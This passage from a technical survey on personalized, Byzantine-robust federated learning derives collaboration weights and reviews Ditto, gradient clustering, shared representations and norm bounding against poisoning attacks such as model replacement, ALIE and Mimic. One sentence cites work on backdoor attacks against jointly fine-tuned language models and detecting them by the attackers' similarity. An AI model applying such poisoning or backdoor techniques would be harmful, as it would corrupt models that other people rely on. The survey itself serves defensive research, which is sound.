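An approach that takes less computation is to train one shared model and one local model per client, then mix the two. *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026) does this on the grounds that a client should not have to choose entirely between a local and a federated model. *Personalized and Resilient Distributed Learning Through Opinion Dynamics* (2025) also found in its tests that this works well. Mixing the finished estimates gives the same answer as mixing the losses when estimating an average, but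 generally not when training a neural network, so the theory below does not automatically cover this approach.

### The best level for estimating an average

When each client estimates an average, its loss is the mean squared distance between the estimate and its data. The minimizer of the mixed objective is then (1 − λ) times the client's own sample average plus λ times the average over honest clients. The client replaces the second average with the output of its robust rule. The resulting estimate has three sources of error.

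The first is sampling error. Let v = σ²/m be the variance of one client's estimate, where σ² is the variance of its data. If there are many honest clients, their combined average has almost no sampling error, so about (1 − λ)²v remains.

Relying on the group also adds λ²b² to the error, where b is the distance between the client's true average and the average of the honest clients' true averages.

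The attackers cause the rest of the error. A rule with robustness coefficient κ has a squared error of at most κ times the spread of the honest estimates. Sampling contributes v to that spread, and differences between the clients' true averages contribute Δ², the average squared distance of those averages from their mean. The attack therefore adds at most λ²κ(v + Δ²).

Allouah and colleagues prove that the client's expected squared error is at most three times the sum

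(1 − λ)²v + λ²(b² + κ(v + Δ²)).

The factor of three comes from a general inequality, that the square of a sum of three numbers is at most three times the sum of their squares. It multiplies everything equally, so it does not affect which λ makes the bound smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − λ)v = λ(b² + κ(v + Δ²)), and therefore

λ* = v/((1 + κ)v + b² + κΔ²).

The exact version multiplies v by 1 − 1/(n − f), which makes almost no difference with hundreds of clients. This is Grimberg and colleagues' formula, with b² + κ(v + Δ²) as the error of the group's estimate.

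λ* falls towards zero as b or Δ grows. It also falls as the client collects more data, because v shrinks. Even if all honest clients have the same true average, λ* is only 1/(1 + κ), because attackers can still hide within the sampling noise. The client's own difference b affects λ* even without attackers, but the group-wide difference Δ matters only when there are some.

### A simulation with 600 clients

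Allouah and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data from 600 clients, each holding 20 data points. By default, 100 clients were adversarial and each client's data had a standard deviation of 15. The researchers drew the honest clients' true averages from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation σ_h = 2. The adversarial clients used sign flipping, and the honest ones combined estimates using nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM) followed by a trimmed mean. For each setting, the researchers measured the average error over 20 runs at different values of λ.

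To calculate λ*, they replaced both b² and Δ² with the variance of the true averages, here 4, and took κ to be f/(n − 2f), which is 100/400 or 0.25. The variance of one client's estimate is 15²/20 = 11.25, so

λ* = 11.25/(1.25 · 11.25 + 4 + 0.25 · 4) ≈ 0.59.

The table shows how the formula's answer changes when one setting changes and the others stay at their defaults.

| Setting | κ | λ* |
|---|---|---|
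| Default (f = 100, σ_h = 2, σ = 15) | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| No adversarial clients | 0 | 0.74 |
| f = 50 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| f = 150 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Identical true averages (σ_h = 0) | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| σ_h = 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Less variable data (σ = 7) | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| More variable data (σ = 31) | 0.25 | 0.74 |

These values are for a typical client, and individual clients can differ a lot. At the default settings, a client should use a λ of about 0.75 if its true average equals the group's, and about 0.36 if its true average is 4 away, or two standard deviations.

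In all three series of simulated tests, the λ with the lowest error followed trends similar to those of the formula. When clients differed little, the best λ was close to 1 and personalisation hardly helped. As the data became more variable, the best λ rose but never reached 1, because a substantial share of clients were adversarial. With 150 adversarial clients, a well-chosen λ halved the error compared with local training.

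That halving agrees well with the theory, since λ* is 0.49 and the formula of Grimberg and colleagues implies a reduction of 49%. It is also close to the most that a mixture can gain over both local training and full collaboration. A mixture has the greatest advantage when the two are equally good, and at this setting the same formula gives full collaboration an error only about 3% higher than local training. At the default setting, full collaboration has about 70% of the error of local training, and the best mixture has about 41%.

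The choice of κ weakens this agreement as a test of the theory. The value f/(n − 2f) is the lower limit for any rule, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) still lists that limit unchanged. Nobody has proved that the trimmed mean with NNM achieves it. With 100 adversarial clients out of 600, the κ that Allouah and colleagues proved for this combination is 4.6, which would make λ* about 0.13 instead of 0.59. The simulation therefore supports the form of the formula, but with a κ far smaller than the proven one. It also covers only one attack on a single number, and a subtler attack might have made a lower λ better.

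### From averages to classifiers

Allouah and colleagues extend the argument to classification with two classes, where a model might separate fraudulent websites from genuine ones. The quantity of interest is the client's excess loss, meaning how much higher the trained model's expected loss on new cases from the client's own source is than that of the best available model. After many training steps, this excess is, with high probability, at most

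5sλ²κG²/μ² + 2λΦ + 4β · √(((1 − λ + λ/(n − f))² + λ²/(n − f))/m).

Another term accounts for unfinished training and shrinks by a constant factor with every step. The constant s is still an upper limit on how quickly gradients change, and μ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards.

The first term is the error that attackers cause. At a given model, the robust rule's squared error is at most κG², where G is the gradient dissimilarity. Only a fraction λ of the rule's output enters the client's step, so the attack moves the final model by a distance proportional to λ. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of this distance, so the term contains λ², and halving the collaboration level λ cuts the error to a quarter.

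The second term accounts for the loss added by fitting the model partly to other clients' data. The discrepancy Φ is an upper limit on the difference between any model's expected loss on the client's own distribution and its expected loss averaged over all honest clients. For example, if the loss is the error rate and Φ = 0.06, a model with an average error rate of 10% across honest clients has an error rate between 4% and 16% for this client. The proof applies this limit twice, once to the trained model and once to the best possible one, which produces the factor of 2.

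G depends on how far honest clients' gradients spread around their mean, while Φ depends on how far one client's data are from the group's. A general hospital among very specialised ones may have a small Φ because its patients resemble the overall mix, even though G is large. It would lose little by training for the group's average patient, but the differences among the specialists would make it easier for attackers to send harmful gradients that look honest.

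The last term is the sampling error, the only one that collaboration reduces. It is 4β/√m when a client trains alone. In a group with 17 honest clients, it falls to about 54% of that at λ = 0.5 and to 25% at λ = 1. The factor β is √(P · log(em/P)) + √(log(1/δ)), where δ is the probability that the bound fails and e is the base of natural logarithms. P is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the family of models can fit. A richer family needs more data to avoid fitting chance patterns in the sample, so a client using it has more to gain from collaborating.

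The case for collaboration depends on the sampling error. Allouah and colleagues point out in their slides on the paper that local training would seem best if one considered only the optimisation error, because attackers cannot affect a client that ignores them.

### A rule for when to train alone

No simple formula gives the λ that minimises this bound exactly. Allouah and colleagues simplify it by assuming many clients and training steps, splitting the square root into two parts, and dropping constants and logarithms. The result is

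λ* ≈ (√(P/m) − Φ)/((f/n) · G²),

with negative values replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1.

The numerator compares a client's shortage of data with how unusual its data are. If Φ is greater than √(P/m), λ* is zero and the client should train alone, however few adversarial clients there are. If Φ is smaller, some collaboration is worthwhile, but the denominator lowers λ* as the share of adversarial clients and the differences between honest clients grow.

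For example, take a model family with P = 10 and a client with 1,000 data points, so that P/m = 0.01 and its square root is 0.1. If Φ = 0.06, G² = 1 and 15% of the clients are adversarial, then

λ* ≈ (0.1 − 0.06)/0.15 ≈ 0.27.

If half as many clients were adversarial, λ* would be about 0.53, and if only 4% were, the client should collaborate fully. With 4,000 data points instead of 1,000, the square root would fall to 0.05, which is below Φ, so the client should leave the group even if everyone in it is honest.

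Some evidence suggests that real clients can be in this last position. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) reports that when clients' data differed strongly, local training beat both federated learning and a model trained centrally on the pooled data.

### Minimising a bound and minimising the error

Both formulas give the λ that minimises an upper bound on the error, which may not minimise the error itself. In the simulation with 150 adversarial clients, local training has an expected squared error of 11.25. The bound at the best λ is about 17, because of the factor of three, so it does not guarantee that collaborating helps. Yet the best mixture in the simulation had only about half the local error. With many clients, the bound guarantees an improvement over local training only when λ* is above two thirds.

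The bound also does not account for the direction of an attack, because it is based on squared distances. If honest clients average 10 and attackers pull the group's figure down to 9, a client whose true average is 8 benefits, while a client whose true average is 12 is harmed more than it would be by the attack or the difference alone.

The problem is more serious for classifiers because the simplified rule drops constants that matter. In the example above, if s and μ both equal 1, κ is f/(n − 2f), and the bound must hold with 95% probability, restoring the constants and logarithms raises λ* from 0.27 to about 0.49. If μ is 0.5 instead, λ* falls to about 0.12. The discrepancy at which the client should train alone also changes, from 0.1 to about 0.58.

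With these numbers, the bound on the excess loss from local training is about 1.2, even though Allouah and colleagues assume that no loss exceeds 1. This bound is too loose for a client to use in choosing λ, so the client would need another method. The rule is better read as a description of what raises or lowers λ.

### The assumption of strong convexity

The classification result also requires each client's loss to be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount μ and so has a single minimum. Logistic regression, a standard method for two-class problems, can satisfy this condition, usually with a penalty on large parameters, but neural networks do not.

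The proof uses strong convexity to limit how far attackers can move the final model. If the loss is ½μθ², its gradient is μθ, and an attack that adds a constant error of 0.1 to the gradient moves the minimum by 0.1/μ. With μ = 1 the model moves by 0.1, and with μ = 0.01 it moves by 10. A neural network's loss is often almost flat in some directions, so the bound would be very large or infinite. The weaker guarantee for a single shared model does not need this assumption.

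*Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) proves that a partial collaboration method converges for non-convex losses as well as convex ones. At each step, clients use the gradients to decide whom to work with, instead of fixing one weight for the whole group. The convergence result makes it more plausible that partial collaboration works for neural networks, but it does not extend the formula for λ to them.

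### Why one formula jumps when nobody attacks

The two formulas give different results when there are no adversarial clients. For averages, κ is zero and λ* becomes v/(v + b²), which falls gradually from 1 towards 0 as the client's distance from the group grows. In the rule for classifiers, the denominator becomes zero, so the result jumps from 1 to 0 as Φ rises past √(P/m).

The reason is the shape of the two bounds. For averages, the error from differences between clients is λ²b², which is negligible for a small λ, while the sampling error falls as soon as λ rises above zero. A small amount of collaboration therefore always helps. For classifiers, the error from differences is 2λΦ, which rises at a constant rate from the start. After Allouah and colleagues split the square root, the sampling error also falls at a constant rate. Without attackers, the bound is then a straight line in λ,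 so it is lowest with either no collaboration or full collaboration.

Splitting the root causes part of the jump. With 20 honest clients and no attackers, minimising the unsplit bound makes λ change more gradually. The best λ is about 0.8 when Φ is 64% of 2β/√m, about 0.5 at 89%, and reaches zero at 95%. Above that point, minimising the unsplit bound still means that the client trains alone.

Even that remaining cut-off may come more from the bound than from the problem itself. When a loss is smooth and strongly convex, training with a small λ moves the model only slightly away from the client's own optimum, where the loss is nearly flat. The resulting increase in loss should be of order λ², as it is for averages, but the bound's term for it is proportional to λ. Without attackers, a little collaboration would then still help a client with an unusual distribution, though perhaps not enough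 to justify the effort.

A sharp threshold can still be a reasonable guide. In *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) also studied smooth, strongly convex losses without adversaries. They measured how much clients differ by the average squared distance between the clients' best models and the mean of those models. When this distance is below a threshold of order 1/m, federated averaging has the best possible worst-case error up to a constant factor, and above the threshold local training does. A client could therefore train both models, test them and keep the better one.

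For averages, that constant factor is at most two, because the best mixture has an error of e₀e₁/(e₀ + e₁), which is never less than half the smaller of e₀ and e₁. Before the attack, the hospital with 20 records had an error of 5 alone and 4 with the group's figure. Choosing the better of the two gives 4, while the best mixture gives 2.2, a difference that a hospital would notice. Chen and colleagues warn that the constants their analysis ignores are crucial in practice.

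## The view that clients should share only part of what they learn

The collaboration level λ is a single weight that a client applies to the whole group and to every parameter of its model. A client can be more selective by keeping a private model and using the shared one only as a guide, by working only with clients whose data resemble its own, or by sharing only some layers of a neural network. Supporters of these designs argue that attackers do much of their damage by sending updates that look like ordinary differences between honest clients, so a system becomes more robust if clients with different data no longer have to agree on everything.

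### A private model tied to the shared one

Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*, gave each client two models. One is the ordinary shared model w, which all clients train together. The other is a private model vᵢ, which client i chooses to minimise

Lᵢ(vᵢ) + (c/2) · ‖vᵢ − w‖².

The first term is the client's loss on its own data, and the second, weighted by c, penalizes distance from the shared model w. At c = 0 the client trains alone, and as c grows its private model approaches w.

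For a client estimating an average, with half the squared distance as its loss, this gives a mixture in which the group's figure has a weight of c/(1 + c). The hospital with 20 records did best with a weight of 0.44, which corresponds to c = 0.8. For a neural network, Ditto and the previous section's mixed objective generally give different models, because penalizing the distance between parameters is not the same as mixing losses.

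In each round, Ditto works as follows.

1. The server sends w to the selected clients.
2. Each client trains a copy of w on its own data and returns the change, as in federated averaging.
3. The client also takes several steps on its private model, each of the form new v = v − η · (∇L(v) + c · (v − w)), where η is the step size.
4. The server averages the changes from step 2 to produce the next w.

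The private models never leave the clients and have no effect on w, so Ditto needs no extra communication. Each client does more computing, however, and must store its private model between rounds. A stored model is of little use to a phone that takes part only once, but such a phone could instead download the finished w and fine-tune it with the same penalty. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches with 20% of clients sending enlarged harmful updates. Training both models together worked better than fine-tuning afterward, even though the researchers picked the best number of fine-tuning steps. They suggest that the private models benefit from w in the early rounds, before attackers have corrupted it.

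Li and colleagues also calculated the best penalty strength for estimating an average. Let v be the variance of one client's estimate, σ_h² the variance of honest clients' true averages, and σ_a² the larger variance of the adversarial clients' averages. Then

c* = v/(σ_h² + f/(n(n − 1)) · (σ_a² − σ_h²)).

Like λ*, this falls as clients collect more data, differ more or face stronger attacks. However, the attack has little effect in a large group. In the simulation with 600 clients described earlier, v was 11.25 and σ_h was 2. If 100 of the clients are adversarial and σ_a is 20, the best weight on the shared figure falls only from 0.74 to 0.73 under this formula, but to 0.59 under the formula for λ*. The drop is small because Li and colleagues scatter the adversarial averages around the same centre as the honest ones, so their errors mostly cancel. Attackers who all pushed in one direction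 would do far more harm.

### How Ditto performs under attack

Li and colleagues tested three attacks. In the first, adversarial clients trained on wrong labels. In the second, they sent random parameters, and in the third, called model replacement, they enlarged a harmful update until it dominated the average. The table shows honest clients' average accuracy, in per cent, on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and FEMNIST (handwritten characters, with each writer as a client). The server combined updates by plain averaging.

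| Dataset and attack | Adversarial clients | Shared model | Local training | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, no attack | 0% | 91.1 | 87.6 | 94.3 |
| Fashion MNIST, wrong labels | 50% | 85.5 | 87.6 | 93.7 |
| Fashion MNIST, wrong labels | 80% | 75.3 | 87.9 | 90.7 |
| Fashion MNIST, model replacement | 20% | 55.1 | 87.4 | 90.2 |
| Fashion MNIST, model replacement | 50% | 27.5 | 87.6 | 87.3 |
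| FEMNIST, no attack | 0% | 80.4 | 62.8 | 83.4 |
| FEMNIST, wrong labels | 50% | 72.7 | 62.7 | 76.2 |
| FEMNIST, random parameters | 50% | 70.3 | 62.7 | 70.0 |
| FEMNIST, model replacement | 10% | 51.7 | 62.2 | 68.5 |
| FEMNIST, model replacement | 20% | 31.4 | 62.0 | 61.3 |

Ditto usually beat both the shared model and local training. Under the strongest model replacement attack, it only about matched local training, as one would expect if the shared model no longer helped.

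Averaged over all datasets and attacks, Ditto was about 6 percentage points more accurate than the strongest robust rule that Li and colleagues tried. That margin overstates Ditto's advantage against attackers, because Ditto gave each client its own model, while the robust rules produced one model for all clients. Even without an attack, Ditto was about 3 points more accurate than the shared model.

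Each client chose c by testing a few values on held-out data, from 0.05 to 0.2 under a strong attack and from 0.1 to 2 otherwise. Li and colleagues made this choice easier by assuming that the client could tell which kind of attack it faced.

Other personalised models did almost as well. In a separate comparison on FEMNIST, with half the clients holding wrong labels, Ditto reached 76.7%, ordinary fine-tuning of the shared model reached 73.4%, and a mixing method from Mansour and colleagues reached 72.6%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, fine-tuning and Ditto both reached 72.1% under the same attack. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a private model at all.

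Private models also ease a conflict between robustness and fairness, which Li and colleagues define as similar accuracy for every client. One way to make a single shared model fairer is to give more weight to clients with high losses, but poisoned data also produce high losses. When half the clients had wrong labels, the accuracy of one such method on Fashion MNIST fell from 90.9% to 63.7%, a much larger drop than the plain shared model's. Robust rules have the opposite problem, since they may discard updates from honest clients with unusual data. In Ditto, a client can fit its unusual data in its private model without needing more influence on the shared one.

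### Working only with similar clients

Ditto still pulls every client's model toward one shared model, which works poorly if the clients fall into groups that need different models. Clustering methods let each client train only with similar clients.

Werner, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning*, proposed a method in which each client sends its model to all the others and receives their gradients at that model. The client combines these gradients by the same calculation as the truncated-quadratic rule of Wang and colleagues, in which gradients beyond a chosen radius have no effect. The calculation starts from the client's own gradient, so it finds the group of gradients around that one. The client uses the result for its next training step.

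The clients have to compare gradients at the same model. Suppose one client's loss is θ²/2 and another's is (θ − 2)²/2. Once each has trained its own model, both gradients are zero, and a server that compared them would wrongly group the two clients together. At the first client's model, however, the gradients are 0 and −2. Repeating this check in every round also lets a client recover from an earlier mistake. However, n clients must exchange about n² models and gradients per round, as in the algorithm for partial collaboration, and every client sees the others' models, which reduces privacy. Werner and colleagues also describe a version that needs less communication because it compares momentum on the server, but its guarantee requires clients in the same cluster to have identically distributed momentum.

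When the clients in a cluster all estimate the same average, the expected squared error is, up to constant factors, at most

σ²/k + σ³/D + (f/n) · σD,

where σ² is the variance of one client's estimate, k is the number of clients in the cluster and D is the distance between clusters. The first term is the usual error of averaging k estimates. The second is the cost of not knowing who belongs to the cluster, which is lower when clusters are farther apart. The third comes from attackers, who do most harm by placing their values just inside the radius. Werner and colleagues set the radius at about √(σD), so the harm grows with D.

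For example, with 100 clients in clusters of 25, σ = 1 and D = 10, a client alone has an error of 1. With five attackers, the three terms are 0.04, 0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.64, so joining the cluster helps. With ten attackers, they add up to 1.14, and the bound no longer shows a benefit. The ignored constants could raise or lower the number of attackers at which this happens.

For training a model, Werner and colleagues prove a result without the permanent error of order κG² that limits a single shared model. Even with attackers present, the average squared gradient of each client's own loss keeps falling towards zero as training continues. The proof covers non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, but relies on the strong assumption that whenever the cluster's average gradient is zero, every member's gradient is zero. Under this assumption, honest members' gradients differ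 less as the model improves, which leaves attackers less variation to hide in.

In their main test, Werner and colleagues divided 300 MNIST clients into four clusters. In one version, they rotated the images by a different angle in each cluster. In the other, they shifted the labels, so that an image labelled 3 in one cluster was labelled 4 in the next, and no single model could be right for every client. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

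| Method | Rotated pictures | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 46.6 | 22.2 |
| Ditto, with c = 1 | 62.0 | 61.7 |
| Local training | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Clustering by gradients | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| Training within the true clusters | 84.7 | 85.1 |

Clustering beat local training by 4.1 and 1.8 points, less than a third of what clients would have gained by knowing their true clusters. Part of the shortfall may have arisen because Werner and colleagues, to save computation, randomly split the clients into 16 subgroups in each round, which left a client with only about four partners from its own cluster. Ditto did worse than local training because they fixed its penalty strength, and when they tuned it, the best value was zero.

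They also tested attacks on four clusters, each with 50 honest and 50 adversarial clients, a larger adversarial share than the theorem allows for clusters of this size. Clustering reached high accuracy when the adversarial clients sent very large gradients or gradients with the opposite sign, while plain averaging failed. A client can tolerate this many adversarial clients because it starts from one gradient it can trust, its own. But the gradients in both attacks are easy to tell apart from the client's own, and the researchers did not test the worst attack according to their analysis, in which adversarial clients send values just inside the radius.

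### Similar clients and honest clients

A collaboration graph replaces fixed clusters with a separate weight for each pair of clients. *Personalized Federated Learning with Inferred Collaboration Graphs* (Ye, Ni and colleagues, 2023) introduced pFedGraph, in which the server sets these weights from the similarity of the clients' models and the sizes of their datasets. The server then sends each client its own weighted average of the models to help train its local model. Ye and colleagues report that the method beat 14 others across different levels of data heterogeneity and in several tests with malicious clients.

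*Decentralized Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) shows how such a graph can change during training. In a test on CIFAR-10, 40 of 100 clients changed their labels in the same way. Many honest clients chose them as partners at first, but did so less often over time and eventually stopped. In a second version of the test, the clients with changed labels also chose partners, and on average less than 10% of an honest client's connections were with them. These clients had a different task and did not try to look useful, so the test is better evidence about faulty labels than about a determined attacker.

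Similarity can even be a warning sign. *FedGraph* (2026) examined backdoor attacks on language models that clients fine-tune together, and found that the malicious updates resembled one another more than the honest ones did, because the attackers shared a goal. Its defence uses this closeness to detect them. A server that trusted the tightest cluster could therefore pick the attackers. A client that looks for updates similar to its own is safer, but it would still accept a Mimic attacker that copies one of the client's honest neighbours.

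### A shared representation with private final layers

The third design divides the model. In a neural network that classifies pictures, the early layers, called the representation, turn each picture into a short list of numbers, or features. The final layer, called the head, turns these features into a score for each class. Clients that disagree about the right answers may still need much the same features.

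Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, combined this division with robust aggregation. Each round has four steps.

1. The server sends the current representation to the clients.
2. Each client keeps the representation fixed and fits its own head to a batch of its data.
3. It then keeps the head fixed and computes a gradient for the representation on a second batch. It adds this gradient to its momentum and sends only the momentum to the server.
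4. The server combines what it receives with a robust rule and updates the representation.

The heads stay with the clients, so attackers can influence an honest client only through the representation.

Suppose two hospitals predict a patient's risk from one feature x, a combination of age and blood pressure. A unit of x adds 1 to the risk at the first hospital and 3 at the second. A common model must use a single slope, and the best is 2. For a patient with x = 1, the squared error then has a gradient of 2(2 − 1) = 2 at the first hospital and 2(2 − 3) = −2 at the second. The gradients cancel, so training stops there, but their variance is 4. Collecting more data does not reduce this variance, so attackers can keep exploiting the difference between the hospitals' gradients.

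If each hospital fits its own slope, both errors are zero, and so are both gradients for the parameters that define x. The honest hospitals then send identical updates, and an (f, κ)-robust rule has to return that update. Early in training, when x is still a poor combination of age and blood pressure, their gradients differ, but the difference shrinks as the representation improves.

### What the guarantee says

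Toso and colleagues turn this idea into a bound on the average squared gradient of the honest clients' average loss with respect to the representation. Over T rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most

E₀/√T + κσ² · (p/(q(n − f)) + d/q) + (κ + κ² + (1 + κ)/(n − f)) · σ_g²/√T.

The first and last terms fade as training continues. The first depends on E₀, the error of the starting point, and the last comes from the noise in gradients computed on small batches, which has variance σ_g².

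The middle term does not shrink with more rounds. σ² measures the noise in the labels, q is the number of examples in a batch, p is the number of parameters in the representation, and d is the larger of p and the number of parameters in a head. With few examples, each client fits its head slightly wrong, so honest clients' gradients differ by chance and attackers can exploit the difference. More data reduce this term towards zero, whereas a single shared model keeps an error of order κG² even if every client has unlimited data.

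The bound is too loose to predict an actual error. The network that Toso and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has at least 300,000 shared parameters, and each client had 500 training images, so d/q is at least 600. The theory also assumes that clients draw two new batches in every round. Training for 100 rounds would take 200q examples per client, but real clients reuse the examples they have.

The main result also does not show that a client does better in the group than alone. Its bound on prediction error contains a term of order σ²d/q that does not shrink as honest clients join, and a client training alone would have an error of about the same order. The proof does allow a sharper bound, in which the part of this term that comes from the representation is multiplied by κ. Collaboration would then help whenever κ is small enough.

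### What the guarantee assumes

The most important assumption is that one shared representation lets every honest client predict its labels with a linear head, apart from random noise. If one hospital's labels depend on something the representation leaves out, its head cannot correct the error. Its gradient then keeps pulling the representation in its own direction, and the lasting disagreement between clients returns. Private heads suit clients that interpret the same features differently. It is less clear that they help when the inputs themselves differ, as with hospitals that use different scanners, unless the shared features work for all of them.

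The proof also assumes that training starts close to the right representation and stays close to it. Neural networks can have many different solutions, and the proof does not cover training that starts far from a good one. A client cannot directly check whether this condition holds.

The third condition requires κ to be below a limit that depends on the problem and gets lower as the number of outputs grows. With nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), the condition holds if a small enough share of clients are adversarial, but Toso and colleagues do not calculate the limit for their tests. With 5 adversarial clients out of 55, as in their classification tests, the proven κ is about 1.4 for the trimmed mean with NNM and about 6.1 for Krum with NNM, neither of which is obviously small. The researchers leave open whether the condition is necessary or only a feature of their proof.

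Honest clients must also differ enough that their heads together use every part of the representation. If none of their heads used a feature, no honest client's gradient would correct it. Some difference between clients is therefore useful in this design, whereas it is only a problem for a single shared model.

### The tests of shared representations

Toso and colleagues compared their method with robust training of one common model, using the same network, attacks and aggregation rules for both. For CIFAR-10, they created 100 honest clients, each with pictures from only two of the ten classes. For FEMNIST, each client held one writer's data. In every round, the server received updates from 50 honest and 5 adversarial clients. The attackers used either Mimic or ALIE, which here shifted every parameter by 1.5 standard deviations from the honest mean.

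The table gives the average accuracy on honest clients' own test data, in per cent, when the server used NNM with the trimmed mean.

| Dataset and attack | One common model | Shared representation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mimic | 47.2 | 88.5 |
| FEMNIST, ALIE | 73.1 | 92.0 |
| FEMNIST, Mimic | 70.7 | 92.5 |

The gains ranged from 38.3 to 42.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9 to 22.1 on FEMNIST across both attacks and both aggregation rules. These figures are for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The theory covers a squared loss instead, which gave similar results.

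Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 may have little to do with attackers. Each client's data contains only two of the ten classes. A private head can learn which two, while the common model has to choose among all ten. A client that knew its two classes and guessed between them at random would be right about half the time, slightly more often than the common model.

Local training would have the same advantage, but Toso and colleagues did not include it in their classification tests, and their appendix does not report it either. With 500 training images and only two classes, a client might come close to 88% on its own. The test shows that private heads are much better than one common model for such clients, but not that the clients should collaborate.

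The FEMNIST result is stronger evidence, because a writer produces many different characters and the differences between writers are natural. In the tests of Ditto, local training reached only 62.8% on FEMNIST, far below the 92% here, though the two studies used different set-ups. Toso and colleagues also reduced the number of honest clients per round while keeping five attackers that used Mimic. With ten honest clients, a third of the updates were adversarial. The shared representation still reached about 90%, but the common model's accuracy dropped sharply.

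In a third test, each of 139 London schools was a client and the task was to predict pupils' exam scores. In each round, the server received updates from 20 honest schools and 5 adversarial clients. The mean squared error with a shared representation was about 0.63 in every case. The common model had an error of about 0.65 under Mimic and 0.76 under ALIE, so the improvement ranged from 3.5% to 17.7%. This test does include a baseline for working alone, in which each school predicts its own average score for every pupil, with an error of 0.88. The baseline is weak because a school could train a proper model on its pupils' characteristics. The gain over the common model is much smaller than on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the size of the benefit depends heavily on how clients' data differ.

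### Whether personalisation can rescue a corrupted shared model

Researchers who study deployed systems object that personalisation cannot make up for a badly corrupted shared model. If the shared model contains nothing useful, a client can at best ignore it and do as well as it would have by training alone. A client that keeps relying on the shared model may do worse.

The results for Ditto support much of this objection. Under the strongest model replacement, its accuracy was slightly below that of local training, and when Werner and colleagues fixed the penalty strength, it fell well below it. A client using Ditto can lower c, which limits the harm but also gives up the benefit of collaboration. It is better to protect the shared model as well. When Li and colleagues added clipping on the server, Ditto's accuracy on FEMNIST with 10% of clients using model replacement rose from 69.5% to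 81.3%, close to the 83.4% it had reached without attackers. However, when 80% of clients had wrong labels, clipping slightly lowered its accuracy, from 66.9% to 64.5%.

One result points the other way. When 20% of clients used model replacement, clipping failed and the shared model ended with an accuracy of 6.1%, but the private models trained alongside it reached 67.2%, compared with about 62% for local training. The private models may have learned something useful before the shared model collapsed, as Li and colleagues suggest for joint training in general. The difference is small, though, and Ditto without clipping scored 61.3% in one set of runs and 65.0% in another under what the paper describes as the same attack.

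Clustering avoids the simplest form of the objection because each client averages only the updates it accepts, so there is no single model for attackers to corrupt. A client is still exposed to attackers that imitate its neighbours. Werner and colleagues found that gradients from different clusters lie close together at the start of training, so clients are probably most vulnerable then.

The objection is most serious for shared representations. If attackers corrupt the early layers so that pictures of cats and dogs produce the same features, no final layer can separate them, however much data the client has. Lowering a penalty would not help, because the client has no features of its own to use instead. Toso and colleagues therefore depend on the robust rule to protect the representation, and they tested it only against ALIE and Mimic, not against an attack designed to destroy features that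 the heads need. A cautious client could also train a complete local model and compare the two on held-out data, but this would require extra computation and some data that it could otherwise use for training.

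## The view that simple limits on each client are enough in deployed systems

Most of the experiments described so far gave attackers between about 8% and 80% of the clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues object that nobody could control so many clients in a large deployed system. Two of the four authors worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations. An attacker with 25% of Gboard's clients would control 250 million phones. They argue that attackers can realistically reach only a tiny fraction of the clients in such a system, and that simple limits on what each client contributes are enough to protect a single shared model. If so, honest clients can safely use the shared model, and need a personalised one only if their data are unusual.

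### Which attacks are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers by whether they corrupt data or choose updates directly, whether they can see the current shared model, and whether they adapt the attack during training. The researchers consider only two of the eight resulting combinations realistic.

In the first attack, the attacker corrupts the data on some devices before training begins and never sees the model. This does not require breaking into the device's software, so they estimate that an attacker could reach up to 0.1% of clients. In the second, the attacker has broken into the devices, sees the shared model whenever the server selects one of them, and chooses a new harmful update each time. They estimate a limit of 0.01% of clients for this attack. They rule out the other combinations because an attacker who controls a device can see the model and has no reason to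 only corrupt data, and an attacker who cannot see the model cannot adapt the attack to it.

In an app with a billion installations, these limits would still allow a million devices with corrupted data or 100,000 under an attacker's full control. The estimates come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of compromised devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues support them with an argument about cost. Buying 100,000 phones at about $25 each would cost an attacker $2.5 million. The attacker could instead hijack other people's phones through a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid security software and keep up with frequent changes to the training program. Anyone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider who could reach more than 10% of the clients could probably control the server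 too, and no aggregation rule would protect against a compromised server.

This argument applies only to deliberate attacks. A bug in an app update could affect every phone of a certain model at once, so the share of unreliable clients could be much higher than 0.1%, although nobody would have designed those clients' updates to do harm.

### A limit on the length of each update

Norm bounding shortens any update x that is longer than a fixed limit τ:

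bounded x = x · min(1, τ/‖x‖).

The server then averages the results as usual. In the first section's example, nine honest clients sent updates of 1 and an attacker sent −59 to pull the average down to −5. With a limit of 1.5, the server shortens −59 to −1.5 and the average becomes (9 − 1.5)/10 = 0.75. With 999 honest clients, the same attacker could lower the average only to 0.9975.

If all honest updates are no longer than the limit τ, f adversarial clients in a round of n can move the average by at most 2τ · f/n. To reverse the direction of a step, the sum of their updates must be longer than the sum of the honest updates. One adversarial client in 1,000 can do this only if the honest average is shorter than about τ/1,000, but one in five can do it if the honest average is shorter than τ/4. That could easily happen among five hospitals whose updates point in different directions and partly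 cancel.

The server also has to choose τ. A lower limit reduces how much attackers can change the model, but it shortens the updates of honest clients with unusual data.

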